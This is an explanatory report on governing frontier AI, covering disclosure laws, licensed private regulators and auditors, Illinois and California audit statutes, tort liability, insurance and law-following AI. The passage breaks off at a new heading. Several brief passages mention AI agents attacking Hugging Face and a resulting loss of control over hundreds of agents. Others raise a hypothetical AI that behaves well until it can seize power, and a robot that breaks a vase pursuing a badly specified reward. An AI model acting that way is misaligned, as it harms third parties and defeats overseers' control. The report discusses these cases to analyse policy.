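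If the figure is right, a duty to report near misses could have given officials most of this information much sooner. It would also have produced many minor reports for someone to sort. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still regard SB 53 as a critical first step because it generates evidence for later laws. But they say California must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and must build its ability to check companies' claims.

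### Could American courts strike down disclosure laws?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. The amount of computing power used to train a model probably fits that description.

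Courts may not let California require AI developers to give their opinion on whether their models could cause a catastrophe. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, reasoning that this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument about risk reports. California could reply that experiments can show whether a model helps people make a weapon but can't settle what counts as hate speech. This reply is more convincing for test results than for broad predictions.

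Developers might also object to handing over trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide registration, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to protect. But it also held that the government can require a company to submit data before selling a product if the company knows in advance how officials may use the data. Hadfield's confidential register would therefore probably withstand this objection, as long as the law states clearly who can see the filings.

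In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order itself doesn't cancel any state law, and the agencies would need a court or Congress to do that. A register created by Congress would avoid this conflict, although companies could still challenge it under the First Amendment.

### Who reads the filings?

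Even a complete register is useful only if someone at the agency understands it. New York announced the first full-time employee of its new AI office in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Specialists from the state's financial regulator were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more people.

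If five companies qualify as large developers, they will send New York 20 quarterly risk summaries a year, which should be a manageable amount to read. Checking whether the summaries are accurate will be harder, because it takes people who can test models and recognise when an experiment is missing. Independent auditors could do some of this work.

Hadfield expects the register to help build that expertise, because its staff would see filings from every major developer and could compare them. If four companies reported a dangerous ability and a fifth didn't, the staff would know to question the fifth. But people with these skills can also work for the companies. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports required by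 SB 53.

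## Licensed private regulators and independent auditors

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose letting private companies employ the experts that public agencies struggle to hire, under government supervision. They first described this arrangement, which they call a *regulatory market*, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In a revised version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they note that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry but now supports a market of this kind for AI testing companies.

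### Two gaps in current regulation

The proposal is meant to close what Hadfield calls a democratic deficit and a technical deficit. The democratic deficit is that private actors decide how much risk the public should bear. For example, the EU's AI Act requires risk management but relies on industry-led standards bodies for much of the detail. This reliance does little harm in a field like food safety, where people understand the risks well, but it matters much more for a new technology that could affect almost every economic activity.

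The technical deficit is that governments can't tell developers exactly what to do. A drug regulator can specify which risks a company must look for and how to run a clinical trial because it draws on established science. No comparable science exists for AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, didn't specify which safety tests developers had to run.

Each gap makes the other worse. When officials can't write technical requirements, they leave the job to industry, which then also decides what level of safety is enough.

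### How a regulatory market would work

1. **Government sets an outcome.** It might require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, without saying how to achieve this.
2. **Government licenses several private regulators.** They can be companies or non-profits, but each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. **Every developer covered by the law hires one of them.** The private regulator writes technical rules and checks that its customers follow them. A developer that satisfies its regulator satisfies the government, and a developer without one faces penalties.
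4. **The private regulators compete.** They can offer lower prices or less burdensome methods. They can't offer to accept more risk, because government has fixed the outcome.
5. **Government supervises the private regulators.** One that misses the outcome or takes bribes can lose its licence, and with it all its customers.

Hadfield expects competition to draw investment into tools for testing and monitoring AI, including AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The law would also need to let developers move their data when they switch regulators, and to keep regulators financially independent of the companies they oversee.

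*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A private regulator has a reason to please its customers. Hadfield argues that public regulators face similar temptations, such as future jobs in industry, and often know too little to resist a company's arguments. She concludes that the risk of capture is "probably not higher and may well be lower" with private regulators, because government can take away their whole business.

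How well that threat works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that a private regulator has two customers, each paying $20 million a year. If it gives one a bad report, that customer has a 50% chance of leaving, so honesty costs the regulator $10 million on average. If it hides the problem, it risks its licence and the full $40 million. Counting only one year's income, honesty is more profitable only if government has more than a 25% chance of catching the regulator. Competing regulators could raise that chance by reporting it, as Hadfield expects them to. But there are few frontier developers, so each customer would matter a lot to its regulator.

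### A limit on help with biological weapons

One outcome Hadfield suggests is that an AI model shouldn't make terrorists or other non-state groups more likely to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. A private regulator would have to turn this into a test. It could give two groups of 100 untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of weapon development, with one group using only the internet and the other using both the internet and the model. If the model helped too much, the developer would have to strengthen the model's safeguards and resubmit it.

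Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 26 of 100 succeed with it. The model appears to add 6 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +18. The model might not help, or it might nearly double a novice's chance of success. To reduce the margin of error to 2 points, the regulator would need about 3,500 people in each group, which is hardly practical for every new model.

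No trial can prove that the increase is exactly zero, so government would have to decide how large an increase to tolerate. It would also have to decide whether success at a harmless task is a good guide to success with a weapon. Officials can't make either decision well without some of the technical knowledge they hoped to get from the private sector.

Supervising the private regulator is harder still. Government can count car crashes and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose customers have too many. But biological attacks are so rare that a regulator with a worthless test could have the same perfect record as one with an excellent test until the first attack. This weakens Hadfield's argument that governments can judge results without understanding the methods that produce them, because for catastrophic risks they would have to judge the methods.

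Government could repeat some of the private regulators' tests itself, much as GAO covertly tested chatbots in spring 2026. Regulatory markets look most promising for harms that happen often enough to be counted. Hadfield and Clark don't claim the approach will work in all circumstances.

### Ball's voluntary alternative

Dean Ball wrote a rival proposal, which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark's, while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private oversight of AI. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission would license private bodies, but developers could choose whether to join one. Those that joined would undergo a yearly audit against safety and security standards written by the private body.

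In return, they would get a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for wrongful injury) when someone else misuses their model. If a criminal used a certified company's model to steal money, the victims couldn't sue the company for failing to prevent it unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it wouldn't have shielded OpenAI from claims over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

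Ball proposes certifying companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and legal definitions of a frontier model soon go out of date. Certification could also cover models that a company uses only internally.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient private body, Ball would tie their legal protection to the body's licence. If the body ignored a serious failure at one company, the commission could revoke that licence, and every company the body had certified would lose the safe harbour. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it might be too blunt to use. If all the leading developers had chosen the same body, the commission could punish it only by exposing all of them to lawsuits at once.

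Ball's scheme addresses the technical deficit more than the democratic one. His commission would check whether applicants were competent but would lack broad powers to make rules. The private bodies would decide what counted as safe. He suggests legislators could set measurable targets once they had data on actual harms.

A voluntary scheme also depends on developers having something to gain. Suppose certification costs $15 million a year. A developer gains by joining if it expects misuse lawsuits to cost $40 million, but not if it expects them to cost $5 million. Ball regards this choice as a useful market test of whether his system is better than ordinary liability. But the choice shows only which system is better for the developer, and people injured by AI might prefer the other one.

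California's SB 813 offered a third design. Its 2025 versions would have had the state's attorney general approve private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, based on the certifiers' plans for limiting risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Legislators later renamed these certifiers *independent verification organisations*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

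| | Must developers take part? | Who licenses the private bodies, and on what basis? | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hadfield and Clark** | Yes | Government, if their methods achieve its outcomes | None proposed |
| **Ball** | No | A government commission, if they are competent and independent | Full protection from tort claims over misuse by others, with exceptions |
| **SB 813 in 2025** | No | The state attorney general, if their plans keep risk acceptable | At first, a defence against injury and property claims; later, a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |

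### Does competition improve regulation?

Hadfield compares private AI regulators to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US securities dealers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve those rules and oversees how FINRA enforces them.

FINRA shows that a private body can regulate a large industry under public supervision. The 1938 law behind it allowed for more than one such body, but FINRA has no competitors, so it can't show that competition helps. The SEC supervises FINRA's rules and procedures, whereas Hadfield wants government to supervise results. Some critics say FINRA has become so much like a government agency that it has lost the advantages of being private.

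**Credit-rating agencies** competed for business before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Government rules relied on ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised, so recognition was something like a public licence. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. Moody's and its two main rivals kept their federal recognition after the crisis.

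Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied competition among the agencies more directly in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch took a larger share of the market for corporate bond ratings, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Supporters of competition would hope for the opposite, though other changes in the market may explain part of the result.

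**Vehicle inspection** is closer to a regulatory market. New York State sets emissions limits, licenses thousands of private garages to test cars, and lets drivers choose among them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited how much garages could compete on price by restricting what they could charge. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could lower their prices instead of their standards, but they might lower both.

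Aircraft certification shows what can happen when reviewers aren't independent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that some of these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

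Both AI proposals would avoid this particular conflict by requiring independent regulators. But the FAA's response to the crashes suggests that a government may also struggle to take authority away from a company it depends on. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify its own work, for three years instead of five. The government needed Boeing to keep building aircraft, just as it needed someone to keep rating bonds. Hadfield proposes licensing enough private regulators that the economy could do without any one of them, though experience with the rating agencies suggests that three may not be enough.

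These cases don't rule out a well-designed regulatory market, because none of them combined competition with close public measurement of results. But they suggest that competition alone tends to make inspectors more lenient when the people they inspect can choose among them.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and could choose the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's environmental regulator tested other ways to choose and pay auditors at about half of 473 factories.

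The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors revisited some factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many auditors recorded readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories responded by reducing their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations.

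The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. The results are also hard to apply to AI because a second inspector can check a pollution reading by putting another probe in the same chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable instrument for measuring the danger of a frontier model. Repeating an AI safety test would still expose an auditor who had invented results, but not one who had honestly used a bad test.

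*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the company buying its goods did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before.

### What legislatures have enacted

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, they must also hire an auditor every year to check that they comply.

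The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may limit note-taking. The final report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

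This checks whether a developer keeps its promises, but the developer still writes its own plan, including the level of danger at which it will act. If a plan allowed the release of a model that gave substantial help to would-be bomb-makers, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed it. Illinois sets no limit on the risk, so it leaves most of the democratic deficit in place.

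Illinois developers will also choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The ban on making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result removes the most direct incentive to cheat. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the Act doesn't provide for anyone to repeat its work. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit.

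According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national standard for frontier developers. Illinois's audit requirement could also have a national effect, because developers sell the same models everywhere and anyone will be able to read the published reports. If Congress passes its own law, developers may be able to comply with that instead, but only if Illinois finds that the federal law requires equivalent audits.

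**California's SB 813** became law in September 2026 without much of its original design. The texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how its main incentive weakened. The first version would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model had been certified. The next version only required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a case about harm, so a jury can consider the audit and still find against the developer.

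An earlier version of the bill defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security, but the enacted version refers to the company's internal controls and processes. Legislators also dropped a planned state commission that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have published minimum standards and more demanding ones.

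A system for recognising competent auditors is still needed. California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations and how they can lose that status. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but only at market rates, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire one, and the California State Senate called the framework voluntary in a press release. Without the liability protection, it is unclear why many developers would take part. A favorable audit might help a developer in court or reassure its customers, but an unfavorable one could help a plaintiff, so the developer's lawyers might advise against being audited.

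**AB 1405**, signed at the same time, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of a company's controls for complying with California's AI laws must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't check their own work, and people can't audit a former employer within a year of leaving if they had a significant role in the work under review. Auditors must disclose in their reports anything within the audit's scope that they failed to assess. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to respond.

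An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| **1 January 2027** | SB 813 takes effect; some of Illinois's other duties begin |
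| **1 January 2028** | Illinois's audit requirement; California's deadline for its rules on verification organisations |
| **1 January 2029** | California's register of auditors and its ban on unregistered audits |

None of these audit duties has begun, so nobody knows whether there are enough qualified auditors, how often they will find problems, or whether either state will act against careless auditors.

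Illinois should provide the first evidence in 2028. If every developer passes, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the companies are careful or the auditors are lenient. Under the Act, even the state is guaranteed only a redacted copy of each report. Gujarat's regulator found out by sending someone to repeat the measurements. Illinois could similarly pay a second auditor to re-examine a few randomly chosen developers, but it would need to change the law to give that auditor the same access as the first.

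## Liability, insurance and AI systems designed to obey the law

Someone injured by an AI product can already sue the developer in an ordinary court, whereas registers and audits need new laws and staff. The prospect of paying compensation gives the developer a reason to take care. A newer proposal is for developers to design AI systems to obey the laws that bind people.

### Negligence and strict liability

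Most American injury claims allege *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Care is due, he reasoned, when

B < P × L

Here *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a filter that would remove a 4% chance of a $100 million loss. The filter costs less than the $4 million expected loss, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. If the filter cost $5 million, leaving it out would be reasonable.

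Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A developer that could afford the damages would buy the $2 million filter under either strict liability or negligence, but a victim suing for negligence must also identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. For a frontier model, nobody may know of one, and the best precaution might have been another year of research.

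In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls the need to prove negligence one of two gaps in current US law. Strict liability would close this gap because developers would have to search for precautions themselves. But they would also have to pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented, which might keep some useful products off the market.

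Juries don't follow Hand's formula closely either. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss research finding that jurors care more about how common a precaution is than about its cost or effectiveness. If every frontier developer skipped the same safety test, a jury might excuse them all. Hand rejected that defence in 1932, holding that a whole industry could be careless.

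### The cases now in court

Lawyers are now arguing over each part of the formula in suits against OpenAI. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan to stop taking her medication over about 25 days, and that she died as a result. Their argument is mainly about *B*. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but they give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. The family says this proves the company knew how to build a hard limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI says she used a model it has since discontinued.

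The suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University depend on *P*, or what the company could have foreseen. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts should be sceptical of such defences when an AI agent acts on its own. Because developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, it proposes relaxing the foreseeability test in the victim's favour.

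OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This matters because victims can often hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proving negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the company settled before a jury decided them. The families in the Florida State cases have since amended their claims, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

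One possible defence, Section 230 of a 1996 law, already looks weaker. It protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but courts have refused to extend it to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. Their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa's suit has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Deception is easier to prove than a failure to take precautions, but liability for deception punishes the false promise more than the danger, and a company could respond by promising less.

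In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make AI liability claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

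The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and counts software as a product, so OpenAI's argument in Florida would fail under it. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this weakens the incentive to take care, because the company treats all disasters with damages above its assets as equally bad.

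Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $50 billion in assets and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| | Cost with the precaution | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone together** | $1bn + 0.5% × $1,000bn = $6bn | 1% × $1,000bn = $10bn |
| **Developer, strict liability** | $1bn + 0.5% × $50bn = $1.25bn | 1% × $50bn = $0.5bn |
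| **Developer, negligence** | $1bn | 1% × $50bn = $0.5bn |

The precaution would save society $4 billion, but the developer is better off without it under both rules. Under strict liability, the developer would need assets of more than $200 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, $100 billion would be enough, because a careful developer owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. But the victims of that disaster would get nothing, and the negligence rule works only if a court can identify the precaution a developer failed to take.

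The problem is worst for small companies. Shareholders in a company worth more than $1 trillion have a lot to lose, although the company's value might collapse after a disaster and leave little for the victims. Even the largest developers couldn't pay for another pandemic like COVID-19, which the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024.

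### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could require developers to insure against harm they couldn't pay for themselves. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil includes this requirement in a wider package, and the required cover would rise as a model's dangerous capabilities grow.

Suppose the law in the example imposed strict liability and required $250 billion of insurance cover. A fair premium would be $2.5 billion without the precaution and $1.25 billion with it, so the developer would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $1.25 billion in premiums. Insurance can therefore restore the incentive without covering the whole trillion, but only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes any incentive they had to take it.

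Many companies insure against hacking, but this does not seem to have made them much more secure, according to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues. It is unclear whether AI insurers will collect enough data to do better at making their customers safer. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 might help, since insurers will be able to read the published reports.

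Insurers may also be unwilling to sell the cover. The costliest insured event so far, Hurricane Katrina, led to claims of about $100 billion in today's prices, less than half the $250 billion in the example. Some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

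A strict insurance requirement could therefore work as a ban. People who think frontier models are too dangerous might welcome this, but others would see it as letting cautious insurers decide which models the public can use.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's other remedy would collect money for a catastrophe before it happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding punitive damages when a company causes a harm that it can pay for and that reveals a risk of a much larger one. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

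The developer in the example creates $10 billion of expected harm but faces only $0.5 billion of expected liability. Suppose the same weakness also has a 50% chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million of damage. If the court added $19 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer would expect to pay the missing $9.5 billion. A precaution that halved both chances would then save it $5 billion, well above the $1 billion cost.

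If the chance of a near miss were only 10%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, nearly twice what the developer owns. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his scheme deters large disasters only when smaller ones with the same cause are more likely. An AI system that behaved well until it could seize power would cause no earlier harm for courts to punish.

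The award in the example is also 1,900 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil regards these limits as the second gap in current law. He has an argument for exceeding them, since the court has sometimes counted potential as well as actual harm. But judges would need a credible estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and even experts disagree widely about how large that risk is.

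Weil's scheme seems to apply to events like the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack did limited damage and revealed a loss of control over hundreds of agents. The victim would still have had to sue. And if each near miss could cost billions, developers would have a strong reason to hide them, so the scheme would work better if developers had to report incidents even when nobody gets hurt.

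### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American insurers would cover a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million, and companies wouldn't build plants without more protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined total. It later replaced most of the government money with payments from the industry. The Act now works in layers:

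1. Each plant's operator buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This raises the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation.

For a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, and no accident has yet reached the second layer. Fukushima would have exhausted it, since Japan's government estimated in 2023 that the disaster would cost 23.4 trillion yen, about ten times the American total.

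*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) recommends a similar system for frontier AI, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Five frontier developers could raise $16 billion by contributing $3.2 billion each. They would have a reason to monitor one another because each would pay for the others' accidents, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do.

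The cap weakens deterrence, though. The developer in the earlier example would take the precaution only if it had at least $100 billion at stake, so liability capped at $16 billion would compensate some victims without changing its decision. Nuclear operators also take precautions because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects their plants. Price-Anderson is therefore a poor model for replacing a dedicated regulator with liability.

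### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Liability leaves developers to work out how their systems should behave. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield examine why this is so hard. They compare instructions to an AI system with a contract that can't cover everything, because nobody can foresee every situation and it isn't practical to write a rule for each.

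Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a designer who rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room and doesn't think to mention a vase in the way. The robot takes the shortest path and knocks the vase over. A human worker would walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either, because she knows that her employer would object and that a court might hold her responsible. Courts fill gaps in contracts with implied terms, and social norms fill many of the gaps that never reach court. The robot has only the reward its designer wrote. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on these outside rules.

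### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. A *law-following AI* would be loyal to whoever it works for, but only within the law. If a company told it to collect unpaid debts, it would send reminders but refuse to hack the debtors' bank accounts. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It proposes imposing legal duties on the agents themselves and, wherever the stakes are high, requiring developers to build agents that satisfy those duties.

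Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, whereas earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to the workshop proceedings.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea of law-following AI to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent must still obey the law, so an accountant who commits fraud on her employer's orders can go to prison. An AI agent does not fear prison, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose designing AI agents to obey the law.

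The case for designing AI systems to obey the law is strongest in government. Immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits, the state may pay any damages on their behalf, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Civil servants and soldiers who refuse illegal orders are an important check on abuse, which a government would remove by replacing them with obedient software. Courts can sometimes act in time. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. However, few victims of government abuse can afford the legal representation that Anthropic had.

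### Legal alignment

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, place law-following AI within a larger field. Besides obeying legal rules, an AI system could use judges' methods to interpret a vague instruction such as "respect privacy", for example by comparing the case with earlier ones. Developers could also borrow legal structures, such as the rules on when an agent must ask for clarification or may delegate a task. Hadfield and O'Keefe are among the paper's authors. It gives four groups of reasons for the approach:

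- **Legitimacy.** In a democracy, elected legislators and public courts make the law, whereas a company decides for itself what goes into its model's rulebook.
- **Structure.** Centuries of real disputes have made the law detailed, and it has procedures for settling conflicts between rules. When legislators amend a law, they also amend the target for AI systems.
- **Safety.** Many of the acts people fear from AI, including hacking, fraud and price-fixing, are already illegal.
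- **Feasibility.** Models are getting better at legal reasoning, and users, companies and governments generally expect them to obey the law. The approach also doesn't depend on how fast AI will progress.

The first reason is much weaker in a dictatorship. The third covers only harms that legislators have already recognised, so a million AI-written planning objections would all be legal. Kolt and colleagues accept that law often doesn't address important questions, and describe legal alignment as a minimum that other methods should add to. Legal alignment would still fill part of the gap that Großmann left in the idea of a fair process, because legislatures and courts are working institutions whose decisions bind people.

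### Three hard cases

In 1850 the US Congress required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. If a similar law existed today, a marshal might tell an AI agent to search hotel bookings for a fugitive. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system must refuse to comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. They find less extreme cases harder, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority with no political power.

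Unjust laws are less of a problem if the system only has to refuse illegal acts, because it can then also decline lawful orders on other grounds. They remain a problem when they require the system to do something wrong. A system that disobeys such a law needs another moral standard, which the company would again have to choose. International human rights law is one possible standard, although governments disagree about what it requires. A system that freely chose which laws to obey would also undermine the equal treatment that makes law an attractive target for alignment.

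An AI agent designed to obey the law may face conflicting requirements from two jurisdictions. Suppose an American court orders a US email company to hand over a German customer's messages, which it stores in Ireland, and the company's AI agent must decide whether to send them. A 2018 US law can require the company to produce data stored in any country, while European privacy law restricts transfers made on a foreign court's order.

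Developers could design the agent to follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where the affected person lives. Kolt and colleagues note that it is also unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. When one country forbids an act and another only permits it, the agent can obey both by not acting. But here one country may require what the other forbids, in which case no design can satisfy both. The safest response is probably to stop and ask a human lawyer.

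*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify, before using AI agents, that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. The proposal best handles cases where an official gives an illegal order. For example, if a minister told a law-following agent to read an opposition leader's email without a warrant, the agent would refuse.

A careful minister could instead have the agent search information the government lawfully holds, find thousands of minor crimes, and recommend prosecutions. Her officials could then pursue only her opponents. Each step might be legal or very hard to challenge in court. *Advice and Consent* concedes that law-following AI can't stop officials from using loopholes. It proposes that Congress ban AI by default in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and approve systems one at a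 time, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. This would add heavily to the work of a legislature that already passes few laws.

### How well models obey the law

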